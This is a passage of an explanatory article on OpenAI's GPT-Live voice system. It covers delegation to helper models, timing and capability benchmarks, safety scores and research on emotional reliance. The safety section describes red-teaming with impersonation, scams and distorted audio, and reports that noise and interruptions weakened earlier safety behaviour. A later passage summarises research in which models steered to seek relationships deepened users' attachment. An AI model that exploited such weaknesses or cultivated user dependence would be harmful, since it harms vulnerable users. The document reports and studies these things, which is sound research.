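The application can also mark a message as a fact for GPT-Live to use later without saying it straight away, such as "Checking Thursday availability", or as an instruction, such as to stop talking about a subject. Each message can hold up to 500 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words.

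GPT-Live exchanges only text with Codex, so delegated questions bring back some of the weaknesses of a cascaded system. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* says that delegation does not automatically send the helper any audio. The voice model receives the nervous laugh in the toast question, but a helper asked to draft the toast would learn of it only if the text mentioned it. A transcription error can also mislead the helper, as "Amante" for "mountie" misled the cascaded system that Billa tested. GPT-Live still has an advantage over Standard, because its voice model has processed the original sound and may notice that the answer does not fit.

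Details can also be lost when GPT-Live relays the text model's answer, because OpenAI trained it to paraphrase the text it receives, whereas Standard reads the answer aloud as written. If the text model writes a recipe with seven steps and GPT-Live condenses it to five, the user gets a worse recipe even though the text model is the same. In the Codex example, the request for two short sentences cuts the answer before GPT-Live receives it. ChatGPT may allow longer answers, but details can be lost in any system in which one model retells what another has written.

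### A conversation about the weekend

Suppose a parent asks ChatGPT for weekend ideas and remembers an important condition after it has started to answer. The times in this example are invented.

| Time | User | Voice model | Helper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 s | "What can I do in Bristol with the kids this weekend?" | Listens | Has the earlier conversation loaded |
| 3.3 s | | Requests a search and says, "Let me see what's on." | Starts looking for family events |
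| 5 s | | "If it's dry, the harbour's a good place to start, and you could ..." | Searches |
| 8 s | "Somewhere indoors" | Stops, says, "Indoors, sure," and passes on the change | Continues the first search and receives the change |
| 11 s | | "How old are they?" | Finds a boat trip, a street market and a museum workshop |
| 12 s | "Six and nine." | Listens | Returns the workshop |
| 13 s | | "There's a robot workshop at the museum on Saturday that would suit both of them." | Finished |

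Advanced would also stop speaking when it heard "somewhere indoors", but it would wait for silence before starting a new answer. GPT-Live can acknowledge the change almost at once while the search continues in the background.

The search continues because stopping the speech does not stop the helper. This is useful here because the first search finds an indoor activity three seconds after the interruption. But either the helper must also receive the change, or the voice model must itself leave out the boat trip and the market. Otherwise, ChatGPT will recommend a boat trip five seconds after saying "Indoors, sure".

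A missed correction matters more when the helper can take actions. OpenAI gives developers a test in which a caller asks for a restaurant table on 7 August and immediately corrects the date to the 6th. To pass, the system must make exactly one booking, for the 6th, and confirm it only after the booking succeeds. *Migrate to GPT-Live* suggests giving each changed request a new version number so that the application can discard results from earlier versions.

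The ChatGPT app also has to show the conversation as text, in a sequence of messages. According to Uberti and Malkani, a server infers these messages from partial transcripts and timing. It may not give a quick "mm hmm" its own message, but may do so for a longer interjection. The wording of the newest message, and even the speaker it is attributed to, can change as more speech arrives.

### Versions and helper models

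Because the voice model and the helper are separate, OpenAI can update either one alone, and it has done both since July.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 8 July | GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini launch with GPT-5.5 as the helper |
| 9 September | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra become available as helpers |
| 10 September | Developers get access to GPT-Live-1 |
| 23 September | Live can use plugins |
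| 15 October | GPT-Live-1.1 and GPT-Live-1.1 Quip begin to replace the July voice models |

At launch, GPT-Live-1 users could choose between three settings, Instant, Medium and High. Instant used the quick version of GPT-5.5, and the other two used GPT-5.5 Thinking with more reasoning. GPT-Live-1 mini could use only the quick version. In September OpenAI dropped these settings and let people choose the helper model and its reasoning effort with the text chat controls, within the limits of their plan.

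GPT-6 Astra reached its first outside organisations on 3 September and became available in ChatGPT Voice six days later. Users of Advanced were apparently still talking to a model from 2024. The biggest practical benefit of delegation is probably that voice users can get answers from a new text model without OpenAI first having to teach it to speak.

Developers have a wider choice of helper, and can pair GPT-Live-1 with a cheap model for taking restaurant orders, with GPT-6 Astra for complicated complaints, or with another company's model. GPT-Live-1 costs $0.05 a minute, or $3 an hour, and the helper costs extra. According to OpenAI's model page, *GPT-Live 1*, the model accepts only audio and text. An application therefore has to send a photograph to a helper that can process images and pass the findings back as text. This may be partly why live video still depends on Advanced.

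The October update changed the voice models. OpenAI said GPT-Live-1.1 and Quip have more natural accents across languages, and that Live uses a wider range of short phrases to tell people it is searching.

The helper model may change again soon after the older modes disappear. KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT Voice Modes Retire 11 December* reported on 25 November that OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary ChatGPT chats on 23 December. TechRadar attributed the date to an OpenAI post on X, but KBY Technologies did not find it in OpenAI's release notes. The report did not say whether the removal would apply to Live. Since Live uses the same model controls as text chat, GPT-5.6 will probably disappear there too, leaving newer models such as those in the GPT-6 family. Someone who moves from Standard to Live on 11 December could then find that the answers change again 12 days later, even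 though the voice stays the same.

### Where the design can fail

Overlapping speech makes conversation quicker but harder to interpret. When a user says "yeah" during an explanation, they may mean "go on" or be answering a question ChatGPT asked a moment ago. *Migrate to GPT-Live* gives the example of "yes" in a call about an appointment, which could confirm a time, acknowledge a question or refer to an earlier suggestion. GPT-Live would make conversation as halting as before if it stopped at every "yeah", but it would miss some replies if it ignored them all.

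OpenAI tells developers that instructions can encourage GPT-Live to stop when the user interrupts but cannot control exactly when it stops, and that it may keep talking briefly. Strict instructions can also have side effects. For example, a rule against all overlapping speech can suppress backchannels that the developer wanted to keep.

Background voices create a similar problem. OpenAI says GPT-Live is better than its predecessors at focusing on the user in noisy places. In its testing guide, however, it still asks developers to check whether background sound leads to an unwanted action and whether an echo of the caller's voice causes a second booking. A turn-based system can make these mistakes too, but GPT-Live receives sound throughout the call, so it has to judge a remark from the next table even while it is speaking.

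Several people sharing one phone are harder to handle, because all of them may be talking to ChatGPT. If one parent says "somewhere indoors" and the other says "no, the beach", the same microphone picks up both voices. The model may be able to tell them apart by sound, but OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* describes transcripts that separate only the user's side from the assistant's. A helper that receives such a transcript could treat the disagreement as one person's change of mind and search for beaches.

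Very long calls can lose information. In the developer version, GPT-Live can hold 128,000 tokens of context, including audio. Once a call has used more than 90% of that, the system switches to a fresh copy of the voice model. The new copy receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, which include recent messages and usually a summary of older ones. OpenAI has not said how quickly speech uses up the context. If each side's audio took 12.5 tokens a second, the switch would come after about 77 minutes. The engineers designed the switch to happen without a gap in the sound, so the user may notice only later, when ChatGPT's replies no longer reflect something said in the first ten minutes.

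Delegation adds a failure that neither older mode had, because the voice model can answer a question it should have handed over. The user then gets the weaker model's answer, even when GPT-6 Astra is selected as the helper. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that GPT-Live-1 and its mini version are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence.

This mistake is hard to notice by ear. OpenAI warns developers that a spoken promise such as "I'm checking that" does not confirm that work has started, because the voice model can say this without producing the marker that calls the helper. A wrong answer about opening hours may sound just as fluent whether it comes from a search or the model's memory.

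Delegating everything would avoid that but make the conversation slow and expensive, so the voice model must decide which questions are worth the wait. *Duopra* (2026) describes several research systems that learn to make this choice. JoyAI-VL-Interaction chooses every second between speaking, staying silent and delegating, while SALMONN-duo learns through rewards that balance the quality of its answers against how often it uses the helper. If the reward penalises using the helper too heavily, such a system will answer hard questions itself, and if the penalty is too light, users will wait for help with easy ones.

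## How GPT-Live compares in tests

For the July launch, OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with Advanced in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. The comparison covered turn-taking, interruptions, flow, naturalness and overall preference. People preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced in 75.7% of cases and GPT-Live-1 mini to Advanced in 69.2%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*.

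That is a large lead, although people did not prefer GPT-Live-1 in about a quarter of cases. OpenAI ran the test itself and has not explained how it chose the participants or the topics they discussed. Ten minutes is also too short to show whether the backchannels become tiresome after a month.

In Engadget's *How to use ChatGPT's new, more natural Voice Mode for conversations*, a reviewer who usually prefers typing was impressed less by GPT-Live's intelligence than by how quickly the conversation stopped feeling like one with an AI. The reviewer also found that it no longer interrupted mid-sentence. During the preview, however, a bug made GPT-Live interrupt Willison to laugh at remarks that were not jokes.

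### Knowledge, web search and customer service

OpenAI also published scores on three tests of what the system can get done. GPT-Live-1's scores below are for its High setting, with GPT-5.5 Thinking as the helper.

| Test | Task | Advanced | GPT-Live-1 (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answer expert-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 45.3% | 84.2% |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 0.7% | 75.2% |
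| τ³-Voice Telecom | Solve simulated customers' problems with their phone service | About 30% | About 65% |

GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%, and Advanced was only 20 points above that.

The telecom test comes from a family of benchmarks by Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. Sierra checks the customer's records at the end of each call, so an agent that converses well still fails if it changes the wrong account. OpenAI used its own variant, with its latest reasoning models playing the customer, so these scores are not comparable with Sierra's public results.

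### How much comes from the helper

Most of the gain on these tests seems to come from the helper rather than the voice model. On the telecom test, GPT-Live-1 solved about 37% of the problems at its Instant setting, only seven points more than Advanced. The High setting uses the same voice model but gives the helper more time to reason, and it scored 28 points higher than Instant. Calls took about 385 seconds at High, roughly the same as with Advanced, compared with 225 at Instant.

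The mini version, which could use only the quick GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 31.6% on BrowseComp. Free users in July therefore got a system that was far better at web research than Advanced but less than half as accurate as the version in OpenAI's headline result.

Artificial Analysis has since tested GPT-Live-1 with two newer helpers on τ-Voice 2.0, a later version of Sierra's test. GPT-Live-1 completed 74.5% of the tasks with GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort and 59.3% with the text model Sol at low effort, a difference due entirely to the helper.

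The same change made almost no difference on Big Bench Audio, the set of spoken logic questions. GPT-Live-1 scored 90.1% with Astra and 89.0% with Sol, both below the 92% GPT-4o scored in text in 2024. A model as strong as Astra should do better, so the voice model may be answering many of these questions itself, or details may be lost between the two models. GPT-Realtime-2.1, an OpenAI developer model that does its own reasoning, scored 95.8% at its high setting.

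### How Full-Duplex-Bench scores a conversation

Full-Duplex-Bench tests conversational timing by playing speech to a voice system and measuring when the system starts and stops talking. The first version covers four situations, which *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) lists as pauses, backchannels, turn-taking and interruptions.

When the user pauses mid-sentence, the system should not start its reply. During a long story, it should make short listening sounds at about the moments a person would. When the user finishes, it should reply promptly. When the user interrupts, it should respond to the new request, and a language model rates the relevance of that response from 0 to 5.

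*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) reports uneven results for GPT-Realtime, an earlier OpenAI model. It started talking during only 1% of artificial pauses and 12% of pauses from real conversations. It replied every time the user finished, after about 1.5 seconds, and responded to 97% of interruptions, with a relevance score of 3.85. But it made almost no listening sounds, or backchannels. A successor could improve a great deal on backchannels, but only a little on most of the other measures.

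Version 1.5 adds background speech, remarks the user makes to someone else, and backchannels from the user. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests tool use, with recordings of real people who hesitate and correct themselves while asking for tasks that take several steps.

### OpenAI's September claims

When OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September, it reported a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. Artificial Analysis found almost no difference on its selection of tests from versions 1 and 1.5 of the benchmark. GPT-Live-1 scored 94.9% with Astra and 97.3% with Sol, while GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 95.7% at its high setting. A 30-point gain over 95.7% would exceed 100%, so OpenAI must have used different tests or combined them differently.

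OpenAI also quoted Speak, a language-learning app, which found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than previous turn-based systems. This is a useful test because language learners pause a lot while they search for words. But OpenAI did not say how many lessons the figure covers, and the size of the drop depends on how long the old systems waited before replying. Speak could also have reduced interruptions by making a turn-based tutor wait longer, though its replies would then have been slower.

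### An independent test of timing

*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) played the same synthetic speech to seven voice systems. It tested GPT-Live-1, with GPT-5.5 as the helper model, on 11 September.

| Timing test | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a short listening sound while the user talks at length | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Stays silent through a 1.5-second pause | 77% | 87% | 46% |
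| Starts its reply within 2.5 seconds of the user finishing | 97% | 93% | 96% |
| Keeps to its answer when the user says "ok" or "mhm" | 97% | 50% | 83% |
| Stops for an interruption and answers the new request | 93% | 90% | 100% |
| **All timing tests** | **86%** | **70%** | **77%** |

GPT-Live-1's lead over GPT-Realtime-2.1 comes almost entirely from the two rows about backchannels. If those rows counted heavily in OpenAI's combined score, that could explain much of the 30-point gain.

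GPT-Live-1's result for pauses looks better than it is because the researchers timed each system from the user's end of the connection, where GPT-Live-1's speech arrived about 1.5 seconds late. OpenAI's server also reports its own timing for GPT-Live, so the researchers could remove the delay. With the delay removed, GPT-Live-1 spoke during 28 of the 30 pauses, and in 21 of 30 turns it began its answer 0.1 to 0.5 seconds before the user had finished. Its overall timing score fell from 86% to 56%.

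For example, if GPT-Live starts speaking 0.4 seconds into a pause and the sound takes 1.5 seconds to arrive, the user hears it 1.9 seconds after the pause began. By then the user has been talking again for 0.4 seconds, so the test does not count GPT-Live's speech as breaking into the pause.

This is the strongest evidence against OpenAI's claim that GPT-Live waits while people think, but some features of the test put the model at a disadvantage. The researchers had cut each sentence in two and inserted silence, so the voice may have lacked the drawn-out "and ..." that tells a listener more is coming. They had also instructed the model to correct grammar on request, which may have made it readier to speak. During the pauses, it sometimes made corrections nobody had requested, such as "You don't need a comma". ChatGPT has its own instructions and connection, so its users may be interrupted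 less often than the 56% suggests, or more often than the 86% suggests.

The other companies' servers do not report their clocks, so nobody can make the same correction for GPT-Live's rivals. Those rivals may also benefit from delay. In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) played real conversations to several systems, not including GPT-Live, and compared their responses with the human listener's. At pauses where the listener had stayed silent, GPT-Realtime, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice almost always produced a reply when they relied on silence to detect the end of a turn. The system's delay determined whether that reply came during the pause.

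He and colleagues also tested whispering. GPT-Live-1 gave a suitable reply to nine of ten requests spoken very softly or very loudly, some of which mentioned things like a sleeping baby. But it did not lower its voice for any of the five soft ones. When the user asked it to whisper, it did so twice in ten attempts, compared with eight times for Gemini.

### On a phone, in noise and in other languages

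Agora's July tests used the ChatGPT app, so they are closer to what a subscriber hears. GPT-Live took a median of about 1.1 seconds to make its first sound, only 0.2 seconds less than Advanced. Consistency improved more, with nine in ten GPT-Live replies starting within about 1.2 seconds, while the slowest tenth of Advanced's took more than 2.3. However, the first sound may only be an acknowledgement.

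When the engineers deliberately interrupted it, GPT-Live took about 1.4 seconds to go quiet, half a second longer than Advanced. But it was much harder to interrupt by accident, and kept talking through all 30 samples of the kind of background speech that had often stopped the older modes.

In the same test, GPT-Live showed a new fault by answering background voices when nobody was talking to ChatGPT. In a noisy room, it did this in four of 30 ten-second periods, while both older modes stayed silent. If someone leaves Live running in a café, it may reply to people at the next table.

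Parloa, which makes AI phone agents for businesses, tested how accurately GPT-Live-1 recognises speech. In *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*, Brückner (2026) reported that it came within about 3.5 percentage points of the best dedicated recognisers on ordinary speech in five languages. It also did well on codes, such as booking references, in English. On codes in other languages it trailed them by 9 to 21 points in German and, in smaller tests, by about 11 to 18 points in Spanish, French and Japanese. In repeated runs with the same recordings, about a fifth of the items changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

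GPT-Live-1 could also capture a code correctly and then say it wrongly. In Brückner's illustration, the system records AB7K42 but reads back AB7K4. A ChatGPT user who listens without looking at the screen could not tell that a digit was missing.

OpenAI may have reduced these errors since. 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-Live-1.1 recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. Developers got access to that model on 20 November, Beijing time, and the independent results here are all for GPT-Live-1, not GPT-Live-1.1 or Quip.

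### Rival voice systems

OpenAI's July comparisons left out other companies' products, as *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* pointed out. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 with Astra ranked first on Tau3, which covers spoken customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. By early December, three systems were ahead of it on Artificial Analysis' version of the test: Phonic 1.1, Phonic 1 and Gemini 4 Live, which was ahead by only half a point.

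| System | Spoken logic questions | Conversation timing | Customer-service tasks | Blind preference rating | First sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 99.5% | – | 82.8% | 1051 | 0.80 s |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 98.3% | 94.5% | 75.0% | 949 | 0.39 s |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 90.1% | 94.9% | 74.5% | 984 | 1.34 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 97.0% | 71.6% | 1062 | 0.81 s |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 89.0% | 97.3% | 59.3% | 1001 | 1.24 s |
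| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | 95.8% | 95.7% | 45.7% | 954 | 1.21 s |

GPT-Live-1 had some help on the customer-service tasks because Artificial Analysis followed Sierra's recommended settings, which included extra instructions to delegate the work and a different kind of simulated caller. The other systems got only the standard instructions. Even so, voice agents have improved quickly on this kind of test. In the original *τ-Voice* paper, they completed 31% to 51% of the tasks in clean audio, while GPT-5 completed 85% in text. In a later post on the benchmark, Sierra found that agents often failed at the start of a call because they misheard a name or email address and couldn't identify the customer.

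The preference rating is an Elo rating, like those in chess. Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜* explains that people complete the same task, such as booking a dental appointment, with two unidentified systems and choose the one they prefer. By the usual Elo formula, a 30-point lead means people should prefer GPT-Live-1 with Astra to GPT-Realtime-2.1 about 54% of the time. They should prefer Grok Voice 3.0 to GPT-Live-1 with Astra about 61% of the time.

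Those margins are much smaller than the 75.7% OpenAI reported against Advanced. GPT-Live's strengths may be less apparent when it books an appointment than in a relaxed chat, but Advanced, with its apparently outdated model, was also easy to beat. The ratings are not very stable either. GPT-Live-1 with Astra was rated 1027 in an earlier copy of the leaderboard, 43 points higher.

### Comparisons with Standard

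Only Agora's test included Standard, and it measured timing. GPT-Live's first sound came about four seconds sooner than Standard's, which is a large difference in a conversation. The test did not compare the quality of their long answers, which matters to anyone who uses Standard for them.

He and colleagues included a rough substitute, a cascaded system with GPT-4o mini as its text model. It passed 38 of 50 spoken tasks, and GPT-Live-1 passed 34. Ten of the tasks involved staying quiet while the user thought aloud, and the cascaded system could not fail these because the researchers gave it each turn whole. On the other 40, it passed 28 and GPT-Live-1 passed 27. So on short, simple tasks, a cascaded system with a small text model from 2024 did as well as GPT-Live-1 with GPT-5.5 behind it.

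None of the tests measured the depth of answers. Answers to GPQA and Big Bench Audio are marked on whether they are right, so a single sentence can earn full marks, and He and colleagues asked for replies of under ten words in their long conversations. OpenAI could have compared depth in July, when it demonstrated both Standard and GPT-Live with GPT-5.5 Instant. Because both used the same text model, differences in length or detail would have come mainly from the voice systems and their instructions.

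The evidence on memory within a single call is better. He and colleagues held ten conversations of 22 to 24 turns about everyday plans, such as a road trip or a grocery list, and asked 52 questions that depended on earlier turns. Some were trick questions, such as which shop to visit when the user had never named one. GPT-Live-1 answered 85% correctly, compared with 88% for Gemini, 75% for the chain and 67% for GPT-Realtime-2.1.

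ChatGPT uses a separate memory feature to remember past conversations, and the developer version of GPT-Live-1 in these tests did not use it. No published score compares how well Live and Standard recall earlier chats.

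## Safety tests and emotional reliance

Before the July launch, OpenAI also tested whether GPT-Live's replies were safe. OpenAI's safety report, the GPT-Live system card, compares GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini with the models behind Advanced. It does not include Standard, so it cannot show whether people who switch from Standard to Live will get safer replies.

Most of the card's categories, such as self-harm and sexual content, have long been part of tests of text models. Emotional reliance is a newer category. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test for it and describes it as "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". In that test, a language model grades each reply, which passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid. A score of 0.88 means that 88% of replies passed. The test measures how ChatGPT responds to someone who may be relying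 on it too much, not whether talking to ChatGPT makes people dependent.

### Two sets of difficult prompts

One set of prompts came from recordings of people who had agreed to share their voice conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI removed personal details, transcribed the audio, generated each model's reply and checked it for safety. OpenAI generated the other set from its own safety policies, targeting rare and borderline cases, and turned the text into synthetic speech.

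OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for both sets, so neither gives failure rates for ordinary use. If one conversation in 1,000 involved emotional reliance and GPT-Live failed in 18% of those, that would be 18 failures per 100,000 conversations overall. The real rate could be much higher or lower, because the card does not give the share of such conversations or how much harder the test prompts are than typical ones.

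The choice of user prompts also favours GPT-Live. OpenAI built each category around cases in which Advanced was not yet giving ideal responses. Even a model that was no better overall would probably outperform Advanced on those cases, so some of GPT-Live's apparent improvement may come from the selection.

| Category | Advanced, user prompts | GPT-Live-1, user prompts | Advanced, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
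|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Some of these gains are probably too large for selection alone to explain. On synthetic prompts about self-harm, failures fell from 28 in 100 to 2. On requests for help with illicit behaviour, they fell from 26 to 3 with user prompts and from 37 to 3 with synthetic ones. OpenAI ran the tests with delegation switched on, as it is in ChatGPT, so the helper model's safety training probably contributed.

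### Why the scores for emotional reliance disagree

GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on user prompts about emotional reliance, meaning it failed 18 of every 100, compared with 12 for Advanced. OpenAI says the difference is not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

The card does not give the number of prompts. If there were 100 and the two models' results are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 points worse to 4 points better. A six-point fall would become statistically significant at around 270 prompts. The result could therefore reflect no change or a substantial decline. It is more worrying because the choice of prompts should have favoured GPT-Live.

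On synthetic prompts, by contrast, failures fell from 28 in 100 to 9. OpenAI says these prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks, while the user prompts often have more ambiguous context, longer histories and persistent attempts to steer the model towards an unsafe reply. It adds that failures on the user prompts can be subtler and less severe.

Two invented examples show how synthetic prompts can differ from real conversations. A synthetic prompt might be "Promise me you'll always love me more than my husband does", which a model can easily learn to handle. A real user might spend 20 minutes describing a lonely week and then say, "You're the only one who gets me." A warm reply could be kind or could encourage the user to withdraw further from other people, depending on what came before. Training on obvious cases like the first may not help a model much with the second.

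The mental-health scores, which cover signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, follow a similar pattern, with GPT-Live-1 improving greatly on synthetic prompts but not at all on user prompts. The user prompts are better evidence about long, intimate conversations because they come from real conversations. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, which free users had in July, scored 0.78 on user prompts about emotional reliance, the same as the smaller model behind Advanced.

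The scores may also miss tone of voice. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024, it scored only the words of spoken replies, except where it was testing the voice itself. If it did the same with GPT-Live, a reply with unobjectionable words could pass even if the voice sounded intimate.

OpenAI can change these scores quickly through training. Between August and October 2025, the emotional-reliance score of ChatGPT's default text model rose from 0.507 to 0.976, after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts. That test used different prompts, so its scores are not comparable with GPT-Live's. GPT-Live-1.1 and Quip may also behave differently from the July models the card describes.

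### Safeguards during a call

A text service can check a whole reply before showing it. In a live call, the user hears the beginning while the model is still producing the rest, so GPT-Live's safeguards have to work during the conversation. They check the user's speech and the model's output. If they detect a problem, they can interrupt the model, steer it towards a safer reply, play a spoken safety message, or show support resources on screen. In higher-risk cases, they can end the call.

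OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's existing crisis support for voice conversations about self-harm, including referrals to expert-vetted helplines. Separate monitors can end a call about biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's internal safety advisers judged that, without delegating to other models, neither GPT-Live model could plausibly reach the company's "High" risk level for such weapons or for hacking. The models that GPT-Live delegates to have their own safeguards.

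These measures suit emergencies better than emotional reliance, which can develop over months of individually harmless conversations. Ending a call because someone seems too attached could also upset them. OpenAI said at launch that it would monitor emotional reliance over a longer period and use the results to improve its safeguards, but it did not set a date for publishing those results.

OpenAI trained GPT-Live to behave in an age-appropriate way with teenagers, and parents can turn voice off through ChatGPT's parental controls. Parents who have linked their account to their child's may also receive a notification in higher-risk situations involving signs of self-harm or suicidal intent.

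To prevent impersonation, GPT-Live speaks only in preset voices and has safeguards against copying a real person's voice. OpenAI has not described those safeguards in detail. A similar system that OpenAI built for GPT-4o caught every meaningful departure from the chosen voice in internal tests, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false. Since 31 July, supported GPT-Live audio has also carried a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that OpenAI's public verification tool can detect. The watermark could help someone check a suspicious recording, but it would not warn someone hearing one over the phone.

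OpenAI also used red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Internal and external testers attacked GPT-Live with the call safeguards switched off, once before any safety training and then in two further rounds. Their tests included impersonation, scams, childlike voices, distorted audio and emotional reliance. Early testing led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance. Voice cloning needed less work because the model already followed the rules.

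OpenAI concluded from the later rounds of testing that its fixes were robust. However, the card does not give the number of testers, attempts or failures, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the test was. For GPT-4o, OpenAI reported using more than 100 external testers, who spoke 45 languages between them. It also reported anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions could weaken GPT-4o's safety behaviour. Interruptions are normal in conversations with GPT-Live, so separate results for them would have been useful.

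### Emotional conversations in voice and text

OpenAI has known since 2024 that people might become attached to a voice. During early testing of GPT-4o, it noticed users saying things like "This is our last day together." It said these examples seemed benign but needed further study, because a more humanlike voice might increase the risk of emotional reliance.

OpenAI then studied the question with the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) first examined 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. They used a language model to look for 25 emotional signs, such as a user seeking comfort or ChatGPT using a pet name. Most signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text conversations.

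Standard conversations showed slightly more of these signs on average than Advanced ones. The researchers suggest this may be because people were not yet used to Advanced, which was new. People evidently had emotional conversations with Standard despite its long pauses and limited expressiveness, so although a lifelike voice may encourage attachment, it does not seem to be necessary.

Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 of Advanced's heaviest users. Most rarely or never showed any given sign, but a small number showed some signs in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would therefore hide the people most likely to be at risk.

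People who already want comfort may be more likely to choose voice, so the higher rates in voice do not prove that voice makes people more emotional. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that assigns people to voice or text at random.

### The four-week trial

OpenAI and MIT ran such an experiment, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports it in full. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to text, an engaging voice or a neutral voice.

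Both versions ran on Advanced, with different instructions. The engaging version had to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and reflect the user's emotions, while the neutral one had to be formal and control its emotions. Each participant got one of two preset voices, Ember or Sol, at random.

The researchers also varied the topic. They asked some participants to talk about personal matters, such as a treasured memory, and others about practical ones, such as how to budget. The rest could talk about anything. The three modes and three topics made nine groups, averaging 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and problematic use, which resembles addiction.

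In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of text, neutral voice or engaging voice on these outcomes. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The summary by Phang and colleagues was more favourable to voice. It reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT. But if an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, comparing them only with people who talked equally long removes part of the voice's effect. There is some evidence that it does, since the most common group among the heaviest tenth of users was the one with the engaging voice and a free choice of topic. The revised result is therefore safer to rely on.

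The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is modest. The correlation between time spent with ChatGPT and the change in participants' social contact was −0.217, so usage accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. It is also unclear which came first. People who had less social contact at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, so part of the link may exist because less social people were drawn to it.

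On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but spent less time with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

### What the trial could have missed

Of the 2,539 people the researchers recruited, only 981 (39%) finished. People who found the daily conversations tedious or upsetting may have been more likely to leave. Nearly 70% of those who finished had never used ChatGPT by voice, and many did little more than the required minimum of 140 minutes over the month. Their experience was very different from that of someone who has talked to Standard every evening since 2023.

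The trial was also too small to show much about the heaviest users. A tenth of its 981 participants is 98 people, or about 11 for each of the nine groups, so it could easily have missed a harmful effect confined to them. The researchers add that assigning topics and voices probably reduced emotional use, because people usually seek it out themselves.

Two later papers that use data from the trial suggest that it affected a preference the four main measures did not capture. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports substantial changes in this preference in both the personal and the free-choice groups.

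The change in the free-choice group is more surprising because emotional support made up only 9.6% of its conversations, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). People's preferences shifted even though most of their conversations were about other things. A greater willingness to confide in an AI isn't necessarily harmful, and the result concerns topics rather than voices. But the same process could affect people who start using GPT-Live for recipes and directions.

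### Whether a more natural voice deepens attachment

*Investigating user perceptions of commercial virtual assistants* found that 18 of 26 users of older voice assistants reported no emotional attachment to them, and linked this to the assistants' lack of human qualities. One user described a one-sided relationship in which the assistant could answer but never ask how the user was feeling. This was a small interview study, but GPT-Live has several of the qualities its participants found lacking, since it murmurs while users talk and can respond to a sad voice.

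*Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that moving from text to voice causes a sudden increase in risk, because synthetic speech seems more like a person than text does, even to people who know it is artificial. The OpenAI and MIT trial did not find the harm one might expect from this. Both could be right if a voice makes ChatGPT seem more human without changing most people's well-being within a month. *Disclosure By Design* also notes that there is little research on how people experience full-duplex voice. The trial used Advanced, so it did not test the effect of listening sounds.

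A model's personality may affect emotional reliance as much as its sound does. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model internally to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment, including how sad people felt when their conversations ended. Attachment was strongest at a moderate setting, and it grew even as people found the conversations less appealing.

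This makes user satisfaction a poor test of attachment. OpenAI's July comparisons measured only preference. A user could enjoy Live a little less each month while finding it harder to give up. According to the paper, this pattern is not necessarily unhealthy, since excitement also fades in lasting human relationships.

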